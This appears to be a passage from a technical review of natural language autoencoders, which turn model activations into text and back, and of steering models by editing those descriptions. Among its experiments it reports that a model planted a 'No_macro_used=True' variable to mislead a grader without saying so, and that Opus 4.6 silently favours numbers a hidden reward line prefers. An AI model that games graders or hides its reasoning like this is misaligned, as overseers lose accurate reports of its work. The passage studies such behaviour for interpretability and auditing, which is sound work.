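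FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The descriptions do not become more useful at the same rate. Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps and found that scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a passage of prose was written and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem. They suggest that facts more useful to the AR may have displaced facts more useful to a human auditor.

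A higher FVE on one model than on another also doesn't mean the descriptions are better. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of the information they contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that this comparison is hard to interpret because the target models differ.

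### Two failures the researchers expected

The objective rewards any text from which the AR can reconstruct the activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected that training might end in one of two degenerate solutions. In the first, the AV writes strings of tokens that mean nothing to a person but that the AR can decode. The two could develop such a code because both are large language models and they train together. In the second, the AV reproduces the target model's input text. The AR is a modified copy of the target model, so the same text would put it in nearly the same state.

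The researchers credit the warm start with preventing an unreadable code. It gives the pair a working system of readable summaries, and the KL penalty discourages the pair from abandoning it. In their tests, the researchers found little evidence of hidden codes, though they think one would probably emerge under enough optimization pressure. Keeping the summaries readable therefore depends partly on when training stops.

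The AV cannot copy the whole source text in their setup, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the source texts are longer. It can also copy only what it recovers from the activation. But Bazzani and Mossing's test with the last twelve tokens showed that an AR can reach most of its normal score from a short quotation, so the length limit gives less protection than it seems to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that some descriptions quote whole sentences, but quotations do not dominate. They suggest that, within a limited number of tokens, describing the model's internal processing may help the AR more than quoting does.

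AlexWortega ran into a different failure with the standard logarithmic reward. The AV's descriptions collapsed into a fixed template, with openings such as "Immediate semantic expectations", while FVE rose from 0.35 to 0.40. The words filling the template must still have carried information, because a text that never changed could not score above 0. AlexWortega's explanation, that the AR memorized the template, is therefore incomplete.

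AlexWortega fixed the collapse by basing half of the reward on a contrastive test, in which a reconstruction has to match its own activation better than it matches the other activations in the batch. The standard reward makes no such comparison. With this change, the descriptions stayed varied and FVE reached 0.38. AlexWortega trained only small sets of added weights, on 9,000 documents, so the collapse may not occur in larger runs.

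## Turning an edited description into a change in the model

Once the AR has converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors, we subtract the original vector from the edited one, scale the difference by a chosen strength, and add the result to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with two edits. One changed the rhyme the model was going to produce, and the other changed which answers seemed to earn a reward.

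### The edit formula

The edit direction is the difference between the AR's two outputs:

D = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Steering then changes the activation h at the chosen token and layer:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ · D / ‖D‖

Dividing D by its length gives a vector of length 1. Multiplying that vector by α‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation h, makes it a fixed fraction of the activation's length. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h. The target model then runs its remaining layers as usual. Attention in those layers can carry the change to later tokens, but not to earlier ones.

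A toy activation with three numbers shows why the method adds a difference instead of putting the AR's output in the activation's place. Let the first number stand for "rabbit", the second for "mouse", and the third for something the description left out, such as the metre of the verse. The activation is h = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The original description mentions only the rabbit, so AR(original) = (1, 0, 0). The edited one mentions only the mouse, so AR(edited) = (0, 1, 0). The edit direction is therefore

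D = (0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 0)

The vector (−1, 1, 0) has length √2, or about 1.41. At α = 0.5, the added vector is 0.5 × (−1, 1, 0) / 1.41, or about (−0.35, 0.35, 0).

| | Rabbit | Mouse | Metre (not described) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Difference added, α = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Difference added, α = 1 | −0.11 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Direct replacement | 0 | 1 | 0 |

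Adding the difference doesn't change the metre number at any strength, because neither reconstruction contains metre. Replacement sets it to 0, although the edit had nothing to do with metre. In the row for α = 1, the rabbit number drops below zero, so the activation points away from "rabbit". This is a different risk, because ordinary text might never produce such an activation.

Real reconstructions lose less than the one in this example, but they still lose a lot. In the earlier example with an FVE of 0.70, the reconstruction was about 28 degrees off, so replacing the activation with it would turn the activation by that much even if the description had not been edited.

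Subtraction also removes any error that the two reconstructions share. If the AR wrongly gave the metre as 0.2 for both texts, D would still be (−1, 1, 0). But if it made this error only for the edited text, perhaps because it associates mice with a different kind of verse, D would be (−1, 1, 0.2). At α = 0.5, the metre would then rise from 0.80 to 0.87. An edit can therefore change something that neither text mentions, and a reader cannot detect that change by comparing the texts.

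The scaling also has a drawback, because it discards the original length of D, which indicates how much the edit changed the AR's output. Moving a comma might produce a D only a hundredth as long as the one from changing "rabbit" to "mouse". At the same α, both edits would push the model equally hard, though the push from the comma would probably mean very little. Checking the length of D before steering would catch such cases.

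### Changing a rhyme

For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from the AV's description of the activation at the line break and edited it. They could have written both versions of the text by hand, since the AR accepts any description. In the version they print, the edit puts "mouse" or "mice" in thirteen places, "cheese" in seven and "house" in two. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

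At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, with roughly equal frequency. If the edit had only made its own words more likely in proportion to how often they appeared, "mouse" would have been far more common than "house". Their similar frequency suggests that the edit also changed the rhyme sound, though it could also be because "house" is the more common word in English.

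The paper's main text reports a success rate of roughly 50%, and its appendix reports that fewer than 80% of completions ended in "mouse" or "house". These figures are compatible because the appendix gives only an upper limit, and the main text, which does not define success, may exclude garbled lines that ended in one of the two words. Since the two words were about equally common, "mouse" alone can have ended at most about 40% of the lines. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a figure of about 50% for "mouse" alone, which is therefore probably too high.

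Many of the remaining lines were partly incoherent. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another included a bracketed note about intending a slightly humorous context. The researchers conclude that the edit did not give the model a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the AR may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

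Direct replacement did nothing on Opus 4.6. Here the researchers gave the AR's output for the edited text the length of the original activation and put it in the activation's place:

h′ = ‖h‖ · AR(edited) / ‖AR(edited)‖

The replacement used the same edited text and removed any trace of the rabbit that was not in the AR's output, but it failed where the addition had partly worked. The replacement may have discarded something the model needed to use the plan. Alternatively, the addition may have worked because it was strong. The AR's two outputs may differ by much less than half the length of an activation, in which case steering at α = 0.5 exaggerates the edit, while replacement leaves its size unchanged. Replacement is therefore the stricter test, because the researcher cannot increase the edit's strength. The failure means that, on this model and at this layer, the edited description did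 not specify a state that produces the new rhyme by itself.

On Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement at the line break consistently led to "mouse". The researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the rhyme planning. The result fits the explanation that the layer was wrong on Opus. Information can move from the line break to later tokens at every layer, so if the plan moves before the layer under study, a change at that layer comes too late. But the comparison changed both the model and the layer, so either could have made the difference. Running NLAs at several layers of one model would settle whether the layer was responsible.

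### Changing a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the edit in the couplet experiment may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Their other experiment avoids this problem because the edited words do not name the answer.

It grew out of an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, that model had broken an instruction not to use macros in a program and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

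To study such behaviour in a simpler case, the researchers borrowed a test from Nitishinskaya and Schoen. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The system prompt contains one line of code, inside a pair of tags, defining a reward that is positive for even numbers and zero for odd ones. The model always gives an odd number without this line, but almost always gives an even one, such as 42, when the line is present. It never mentions the reward.

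A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a similar test, in which a model from late in training has to produce a random odd number while an apparently stray block of metadata reveals a grader. The post defines reward-seeking as "the causal sensitivity of behavior to beliefs about grader preferences". Written reasoning is a poor measure of this, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them. A better measure would be to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Editing a description is a way to attempt this without changing the prompt.

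The procedure had the following steps:

1. Take the activation at the ">" that closes the tag in the system prompt, where descriptions mentioned the reward strongly.
2. Sample five descriptions of it.
3. In each, change the words about reward to words about penalty, so that "even is rewarded" becomes "even is penalized".
4. Compute the edit direction for each description and average the five.
5. Add the scaled average at that one token and let the model answer.
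6. Repeat everything ten times with new descriptions.

Averaging makes sense because the AV writes a different description each time, so part of each edit direction comes from chance differences in wording. If these differences are independent, averaging five directions shrinks their contribution by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and keeps the edit's common effect. Vitenko goes further, averaging over 35 places in one text and reusing the direction on other problems.

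The model gave odd answers more often with steering, and random vectors had a smaller effect. Every answer was still a number, whereas the couplets were partly garbled.

The token's position strengthens this result. At the closing ">", the model has not yet read the request for an odd number, so the activation cannot contain a decision about how to answer it. The edit must have changed something the model later combined with the request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a latent belief about the situation that precedes the choice of a number.

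*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a weaker interpretation. The edit direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that announces a penalty for even numbers. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a bias towards certain outputs. The token's position makes a bias less likely, though a general preference for even numbers could already exist at that token. The position does not distinguish a belief from a representation of the instructions, and it is unclear what further behaviour would distinguish them in a task this small.

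A more practical problem is that the model also gives odd numbers when the reward line is absent, so an edit that merely blurred the information about the reward would produce the same shift as one that turned the reward into a penalty. The random vectors show that not every disturbance has this effect, but they are a weak control because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. An unrelated edit to the same descriptions would have been a stronger control. Asking the model for any integer, odd or even, would also have been a stricter test. If the edit only erased the reward, the model should return to the mix of odd and even numbers it gives without the reward line, and if the edit created a penalty, even numbers should become rarer than in that mix.

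The experiment is also fragile, because small details of the prompt and tiny differences in how the hardware carries out the arithmetic change whether Opus 4.6 gives even or odd answers. Raising the reward for even numbers makes them much more common, but it is unclear which reward the steering test used, since the prompt printed in the paper gives 0.2 and the appendix gives 1. The sample was also small. If each averaged vector produced one answer, as the procedure suggests, there were ten answers at each strength, and a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

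The researchers could not reproduce the setting on Anthropic's public API, which they attribute to the sampling parameters. Outsiders could not repeat the steering there in any case, because the API gives no access to activations. The released NLAs for open models would allow a similar test if one of those models also responds to the reward line.

### Describing a difference between activations

Steering turns a difference between two texts into a vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* does the reverse, using an AV to describe a difference between two activations. Both rely on the assumption that adding and subtracting activations adds and subtracts their meanings.

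The word analogies mentioned earlier test this assumption most directly. They use 573 pairs of words, such as man and woman or Baghdad and Iraq, combined into 30,176 analogies. For each one the researchers computed a vector such as

h(woman) − h(man) + h(king)

and had the AV describe it. The target word, here "queen", appeared more often than either of the added words. The word in the position of "woman" came up in 27–34% of descriptions and the word in the position of "king" in 45–78%, compared with 80–87% for the target.

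The AV might have found the target by association, since a description of "Baghdad" could easily mention Iraq without any arithmetic. The researchers therefore separately examined analogies in which descriptions of the last added word's activation alone never produced the target. The AV evidently responded to the sum, since descriptions of the combined vector still contained the target 77–82% of the time, and 91–95% of the time when they mentioned neither added word.

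These results come from single words in a fixed prompt, read at the word's own token. The researchers also tried a harder case, the difference between a model and its fine-tuned copy on the same text:

Δ = h(fine-tuned copy) − h(original model)

For each of four open models, the experiment used 20 copies, each trained to conceal a different secret word. The prompts were neutral requests for jokes, stories and party plans. Descriptions of Δ revealed the secret word for most copies. The most informative tokens were in the system prompt and its surrounding formatting, before the user's message, so the descriptions could reveal the word before the copy generated any text.

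False alarms were common for a few words. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of cases in which the copy was hiding some other word. Only a comparison with other copies reveals this kind of error. Edits require the same caution, because a word that an AV produces for almost any difference is little evidence of a particular one.

Descriptions of Δ were less useful when the change was a broad tendency. Three Qwen copies had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, money or extreme sports. An AI agent used the output of one method at a time to work out what the training had done, and was graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with an Activation Oracle and 3.55 with Activation Difference Lens, a method that combines steering with simpler ways of reading the difference. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA descriptions typically opened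 with a label for genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the harmful advice only in passing, and the agent mistook the recurring labels for the main finding.

A difference between activations is an unusual input for an AV, because subtraction removes the component that all of a model's activations share. More training can partly compensate for this. Reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the rate at which the Qwen AV named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% on copies it had not trained on. For a Gemma model, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

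A researcher could use the same step to check an edit before steering with it. The AV's description of the steered activation h′ should mention the mouse, drop the rabbit and otherwise read like the original. Describing h′ is probably safer than describing D, because h′ keeps the component that D lacks. A description that passes this check would be only partly reassuring, since the AV and AR were trained together and may share mistakes.

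### Whether edits add up

The analogies suggest that directions for simple concepts combine well once they are vectors. Editing needs something more. For two edits A and B to the same description, the question is whether

D(A and B together) ≈ D(A) + D(B)

The analogy results are not evidence on this question, because they test only the step from vectors to text. The AR is a language model with many layers, and its training compares each reconstruction with a single activation. This training does not require the differences between the AR's outputs to be additive.

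Even if they did, the steering formula would weaken each edit. Suppose D(A) and D(B) have the same length and are at right angles. Their sum, scaled to length 1, contains only 1/√2 of each, or about 71%. At α = 0.5, each edit is applied at a strength of about 0.35. In the couplet experiment, "rabbit" disappeared permanently only at strengths of 0.5 and above, so an edit that worked alone could fail when combined with another in the same text. Raising α to 0.71 would bring each edit back to 0.5, but would also move the activation further from its normal range.

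The effects of some edits should not add up. In the statement "even is rewarded", changing "rewarded" to "penalized" should push the model towards odd numbers, and so should changing "even" to "odd". Making both changes gives "odd is penalized", which favours even numbers again. The sum of the two separate directions would still push towards odd numbers, whereas an AR that captured the meaning of the whole sentence would output something close to the original activation. Comparing D for the double edit with the sum of D for the two single edits would show which happens, and would take only four passes through a released AR.

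## Shortening a model's reasoning by editing descriptions of its doubts

The couplet and reward experiments each changed one activation in one prompt. Vitenko tested whether a text edit could work more generally, by making a direction from one solution and adding it repeatedly while the model solved other problems. The aim was to reduce needless rechecking. Many paragraphs in a reasoning model's chain of thought begin with "Wait" or "Hmm" and go over earlier steps again. In 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko forced the model to answer just before each such paragraph. The answer was already right 42.6% of the time, and in 97% of those cases it was the same after the check.

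Vitenko calls the method VERS, for Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer.

### From 35 doubts to one direction

The direction comes from a single correct solution to a geometry problem in AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Vitenko searched solutions for paragraph breaks where the next paragraph starts with one of 13 doubt markers, such as "Wait", "But" or "Let me verify". Of 42 correct solutions drawn at random, this one had the most such breaks, with 35. At each break, Vitenko recorded the model's activation at layer 20 of 28 and had the AV describe it.

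The last paragraph of each description predicts what text comes next. The "continue edit" replaces that paragraph with a fixed template and keeps everything else. At one of the 35 breaks, the model had calculated an area of 624 where the problem gives 288, and had just concluded that its coordinates must be wrong. In condensed form, the description and its edited version read:

| Paragraph | The AV's description | After the continue edit |
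|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal mathematical text; the solution has run into a contradiction | Unchanged |
| 2 | A sentence quoted as saying that "the solution is inconsistent with the assumption" needs some elaboration | Unchanged |
| 3 | The text ends with "is inconsistent with the assumption" | Unchanged |
| 4 | Next probably comes "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" or "So why is this happening?" | Next probably comes a new sentence, such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." |

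The AV's description fits the situation, but the sentence it quotes is made up. Vitenko did not save the original descriptions, so this one comes from a later rebuild, which gave almost the same direction as the original (cosine similarity 0.996).

The template imitates what the AV writes before an ordinary step. In 289 correct solutions, "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of descriptions taken just before a paragraph starting with "Wait" and in 1.7% of those taken before a paragraph without a doubt marker. "Next" appeared in 18.7% and 41.5%, respectively. The edit therefore replaces one familiar kind of prediction with another, so the AR does not receive text in an unfamiliar style.

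If δᵢ is the edit direction at break *i*, the method combines all 35 into one direction, N:

N = Σ (δᵢ / ‖δᵢ‖), scaled to length 1

Scaling each difference before adding gives all 35 breaks equal weight. While the model solves a new problem, the method adds N at every paragraph break in its reasoning, starting with the 256th generated token. The steering strength is 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation. If the two were at right angles, adding the vector would turn the activation by 45 degrees.

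Generation uses neither the AV nor the AR. When constructing the steering, Vitenko knew that the solution was correct and that a doubt followed each of the 35 breaks. This information isn't available during generation, and the steering applies at every break, whether or not a doubt would follow.

### One edit at one break

Vitenko first checked that a single edit has the effect its text describes. The test used two paragraph breaks from each of 200 correct solutions, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before "Wait". It also included a "doubt edit", whose template predicts "Wait, let me double-check that." Vitenko added each edit's own direction once, at a strength of only 0.25, let the model write 60 more tokens, and counted how often the first sentence of the next paragraph contained a doubt marker.

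| How often doubt follows | No vector added | Random vector of equal length | Doubt edit | Continue edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary break | 8.8% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 6.5% |
| Break before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 74.2% |

This is better evidence than the reward experiment because each edit is a control for the other. Both edits replace the same paragraph of the same description and add a vector of the same length, but at ordinary breaks the doubt edit quadrupled doubt while the continue edit did not raise it. Before "Wait", only the continue edit had a sizeable effect, and even with that edit about three quarters of the continuations began with doubt.

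The single-edit test deliberately used a low strength, because at higher strengths even control edits suppressed doubt, and the test could no longer separate the effect of an edit's meaning from the effect of the disturbance it causes. VERS steers whole solutions at four times this strength, so the single-edit result doesn't establish that the meaning of the text, rather than the disturbance, shortens them.

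### Results on whole solutions

Vitenko used 400 development questions to choose the strength and the starting point, then kept both settings fixed. Before testing, Vitenko also required the 95% interval for the change in accuracy to stay above −2 percentage points. Savings are calculated from all generated tokens, including those in the final answer.

| Test | Accuracy without steering | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, points |
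|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 grade-school word problems | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 (−1.42 to −0.21) |
| MATH-500, 500 harder problems | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |

Only the GSM8K result is within the tolerance. The loss of accuracy grows steadily with difficulty, even within MATH-500, where accuracy did not change on the easiest of five levels and fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Vitenko suspects that steering removes checks that hard problems need, but the tests do not rule out other damage as a cause. For example, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its solutions to the competition problems.

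On MATH-500, adding random vectors of the same length at the same places made solutions 5 to 8% longer and left accuracy almost unchanged, so adding a long vector does not by itself shorten reasoning. The effect did not wear off in an earlier version of the test, where steering removed 99 to 100% of doubt paragraphs at every stage up to the 50th paragraph.

The effects of the edits could also accumulate, because attention at later tokens has access to every edited activation. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the added vectors, and compared the probabilities of the same tokens. Away from the breaks, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less than 20%. The effect may be small because breaks make up only about 3 to 5% of tokens.

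Doubt paragraphs are identified by English markers of doubt, so counting them misses checks that lack those markers and overstates how much checking disappears. On one ellipse problem, the steered solution had no marked doubts but still included a geometric check of the result.

### Simpler ways to shorten reasoning

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to be brief. Vitenko added two sentences to the system prompt, telling the model to solve concisely and not to repeat calculations or explanations. On GSM8K, this reduced token use by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy (−0.09 points). On the 322 GSM8K questions from earlier experiments, which were harder for the model, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it about the same. On MATH-500, the prompt reduced token use by 23.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. The prompt therefore achieves most of the saving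 with a smaller loss of accuracy, needs no NLA, and is readable by anyone.

As a comparison for the vector itself, Vitenko built a difference-of-means direction from 297 correct solutions by subtracting the average activation before "Wait" paragraphs from the average before ordinary ones. With its strength tuned separately, this direction shortened reasoning by 20.1% on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points.

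In a smaller test on 150 questions, both directions at full strength removed about 90% of doubt paragraphs. N shortened the median chain of thought by 55%, compared with 27% for the difference-of-means direction, so N must do something besides suppressing doubt. The template may be responsible, because its example sentence describes the total being calculated, which could push the model towards finishing. Vitenko did not test this.

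*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also builds its vector from labelled activations. The researchers used keywords to sort the paragraphs of solutions to 1,000 training problems into execution, reflection (checking a step) and transition (trying another approach). They subtracted the average activation for reflection and transition paragraphs from the average for execution paragraphs, then added the resulting vector at paragraph breaks.

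DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, stops the reasoning instead of steering it. In Vitenko's setup, the model gives a trial answer at each "Wait" and stops thinking if its confidence exceeds 0.95. Vitenko compared these methods on 400 other MATH problems, along with a ban on the words that open doubt paragraphs:

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, points |
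|---|---|---|
| VERS, strength 1 | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| VERS, strength 0.5 | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| SEAL, original strength | 16.4% | −1.06 |
| SEAL, tuned strength | 18.6% | −1.75 |
| DEER, including trial answers | 37.6% | −2.94 |
| Word ban at the breaks VERS uses | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 |

Halving VERS's strength reduces its savings by 2.4 points and raises its accuracy by 1.5 points, so full strength looks like a poor choice for these problems. At half strength, VERS saves clearly more than tuned SEAL and loses a similar amount of accuracy. DEER saves more than VERS at either strength. None of the methods stayed within the accuracy tolerance.

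The losses for SEAL and DEER are surprising because the papers on both methods report gains. Yang and colleagues report that DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1 to 80.1% on average across 11 models while raising accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0%. Chen and colleagues report that SEAL raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 78.0%.

Much of SEAL's gain depended on how the model generated text. In that experiment the model always chose the most probable token, which can trap a model in endless rechecking. When the researchers sampled tokens instead, accuracy was 79.9% without SEAL and rose only to 81.6% with it. Vitenko also sampled, and used a newer model, so there was probably less for SEAL to fix. Chen and colleagues themselves found that removing as much reflection as possible did not always give the best accuracy.

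Another experiment compared shortening the reasoning with stopping it. On 387 development questions, the model reasoned until four trial answers in a row agreed. Vitenko then continued from exactly that text in several ways:

| From the point where the answer settles | Accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the thinking and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
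| Keep thinking normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Keep thinking with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |
| Keep thinking with the difference-of-means direction | 54.5% | 1,468 |

Reasoning is therefore often useful even after the model appears to have settled on an answer, but the model seems to need only about a quarter of this later reasoning. The estimate for VERS is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to 3.2 points.

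### Larger models and fine-tuned copies

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko tried to reuse the direction on larger Qwen3 models. Vitenko ran the small and large models on the same text and used about 46,700 pairs of activations from matching tokens to fit an affine map from the small model's activations to the large model's. The map's matrix converts N into a direction for the larger model. The fixed vector that the map adds isn't needed, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

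| Model | Tokens saved, 400 MATH problems | Change in accuracy, points | Change on competition problems, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose, for each larger model, the acceptable strength whose saving on development questions was closest to the small model's. The small losses on the MATH problems are weak evidence that steering does little harm, since the larger models solve 98 to 99% of them without steering. Every model lost accuracy on the competition problems, which are a more informative test.

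The direction seems to transfer. Random directions sent through the same maps made solutions 4 to 7% longer. Difference-of-means directions built from the larger models' own activations shortened them by 26.7% on the 8B model and 25.9% on the 30B model, less than the mapped N did in both cases.

Descriptions transferred much less well. Through the maps, the small model's AV and AR reached an FVE of 0.33 on the 8B model and 0.39 on the 30B model. Vitenko also compared the small and large models at breaks where they differed in how likely they were to doubt next. The descriptions of their activations differed in the same direction only slightly more often than chance, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. Comparing the activations directly along N, without any text, gave correlations of 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model. An overseer could therefore steer a large model with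 a direction from a small one while having only a poor description of the large model's state.

Fine-tuning can also build the effect into a model's weights. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct solution it had written to each training problem while steered. Without any added vector, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 MATH problems and scored 0.85 points lower. A copy trained on the shortest unsteered solutions used only 0.2% fewer tokens. After such training, the effect no longer comes from a separate vector that can be removed, and no edited text corresponds to it.

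### Does the effect follow from the words?

The wording of the continue template, a single paragraph, affected the direction more than the choice of examples did. Vitenko wrote five paraphrases of the template, which should have produced nearly the same direction if the meaning of the edited text determines it. The resulting directions had a mean cosine of 0.754 with each other, an angle of about 41 degrees. Directions built from different solutions, or from up to 465 breaks instead of 35, had cosines of at least 0.93.

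A cosine of 0.754 means the paraphrases' directions share a large component, since two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Vitenko kept the original wording after this finding and did not report how well the paraphrased directions steer. Five sentences with the same meaning might therefore shorten the model's reasoning by similar amounts or quite different ones.

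Vitenko averaged the doubt edit over the same 35 breaks to get a second direction, P, which should have made the model doubt more. At three strengths, P changed the number of doubt paragraphs per solution by between −1.1 and +1.3, from a starting level of nearly 30, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Although reversing the meaning of the text did not measurably increase doubt, subtracting N instead of adding it did, from 28.7 to 53.2 paragraphs per solution at a strength of 0.25. At full strength, subtracting N broke the model, and 55% of solutions hit the token limit.

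P and N are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.022, about what two random directions would give. The choice of breaks may explain this more simply than the edits failing to convey their meaning. All 35 original descriptions came from points just before a doubt, so most probably predicted one already, and the doubt edit had little to add. That edit did work at ordinary breaks in the single-edit test, so building P from ordinary breaks would be an easy check.

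Even so, one measurement fits poorly with the view that an edit direction mainly carries meaning. The change in the AR's output had an average length of 200 for the doubt edit, compared with 288 for the continue edit. If the doubt edit hardly changed the meaning, much of that length must come from wording and other details. The steering formula then scales the direction up to full strength regardless of what it consists of.

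An informal experiment in the research newsletter iter.ca (June 2026) also suggests that phrasing matters. Its author had an NLA describe the activation at every token, then added a sentence such as "the assistant likes the color yellow" to every paragraph of the descriptions. This did not make the model like yellow more, probably because such text is unlike anything in the AR's training data. When Claude rewrote the descriptions for the same purpose, the steering was so strong that the model often ignored its prompt. But Claude could guess the preceding text from quotations in the descriptions and choose a continuation itself, so the effect may come more from Claude than from the method.

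Vitenko's NLA was trained on web and chat text, where its FVE is 0.63. Its FVE on reasoning is only 0.30, which may also make the edits less precise. Training on reasoning traces might help, though nobody has tried this with VERS.

### Sparing the useful checks

The continue template is the same at all 35 breaks, so the edited text has the model carry on calculating even where it had correctly noticed that 624 could not be 288. A better control would leave such checks unedited.

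To measure how often doubt changes a model's answer, Vitenko forced an answer before and after each of 43,539 episodes of doubt. The answer stayed wrong in 56% of episodes and stayed right in 41%. It went from wrong to right in 1.8% and from right to wrong in 1.2%. This is an approximate measure of whether doubt helps, because an episode that leaves the answer unchanged may still prevent a later mistake.

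One variant, meant to be selective, used a direction built from only the redundant episodes. This direction was almost identical to one built from the useful episodes (cosine 0.98 to 0.99). It saved about as many tokens as N and lost about as much accuracy.

A second attempt kept N but switched it off where a linear probe predicted a useful check. The probe ranked a break before a useful check above another break 84% of the time, but useful checks follow only about 0.5% of breaks, so most of its positive predictions were false. On 400 hard problems, Vitenko compared the probe with switching the steering off at random for the same share of breaks. The probe preserved twice as many useful episodes per solution (0.48 against 0.24), but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. It saved 20.1% of tokens, compared with 29.5% for random switching, and accuracy was no better.

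### Is the description needed at all?

Vitenko acknowledges not having tested whether the AR alone could produce an equally good direction from two hand-written passages, one about checking and one about continuing.

Several results make this plausible. The direction is nearly the same whichever solution it comes from, and whether or not that solution's doubts were useful. When the AV described the 8B model's own activations before doubts, the same edit gave a direction with a cosine of 0.96 to the mapped N. Averaging seems to cancel details about particular moments, leaving roughly the difference between the template and a typical prediction of doubt. However, the templates copy the style of the AV's descriptions, and the newsletter's failed experiment suggests that the AR needs text in that style.

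Vitenko proposes building the direction from hand-written texts with the AR alone, and repeating the edits without the paragraphs that the continue edit keeps. A further version would keep those paragraphs but take them from descriptions of unrelated activations. Each direction's strength would need to be tuned separately before a run on the same 400 MATH problems. In Vitenko's comparisons on those problems, the uncertainty in the difference between two methods' savings was mostly about 3 to 5 points, so a larger gap would be detectable.

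If the hand-written texts shorten the reasoning as much as N does at the same accuracy, the information the AV extracts from the model contributes nothing to this kind of steering. If they do worse than N but the unrelated descriptions do as well, the AV contributes only a style of writing that the AR can interpret. The content of the descriptions matters only if N outperforms both.

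## Other ways to set an activation from a written instruction

Several systems turn a written instruction into a change in a model's activations without first describing the current activations. Unlike an edited description, which states what the activation supposedly contains, the instruction states what the model should do, such as "Answer with a short sentence about dogs". If these instructions steer as well as edited descriptions, an operator who only wants to change behaviour doesn't need the AV.

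### Running the model on the instruction

The simplest method requires no training. A researcher runs the target model on a prompt containing the instruction, records an activation, and adds it to the model's activations while the model answers other questions. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested which text and tokens to record activations from, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours included mentioning coffee, using many emojis and refusing requests. A steered answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was readable.

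The best of six basic options was to take the activation at the last token of a prompt that contained the instruction but no answer, which had an average success rate of 47.6%. Averaging activations over the tokens of an answer that already showed the behaviour gave only 19.8%. The researchers conclude that the useful information is in the activation just before the model acts. This is consistent with the success of Vitenko's edit, which changed only the AV's prediction of what comes next.

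An activation recorded this way also contains information about the chat format and the question. Ye and colleagues therefore ran a second prompt with the same final question and opening words of an answer but no instruction, and subtracted its activation from the first. For averaged vectors on Gemma-2-9B, the subtraction raised the success rate from 28.8% to 86.3%. The edit formula relies on a similar subtraction. The success rates are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths. The prompts in the subtraction test also included three worked examples, so the instruction alone did not produce the result.

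### Following the gradient through a question reader

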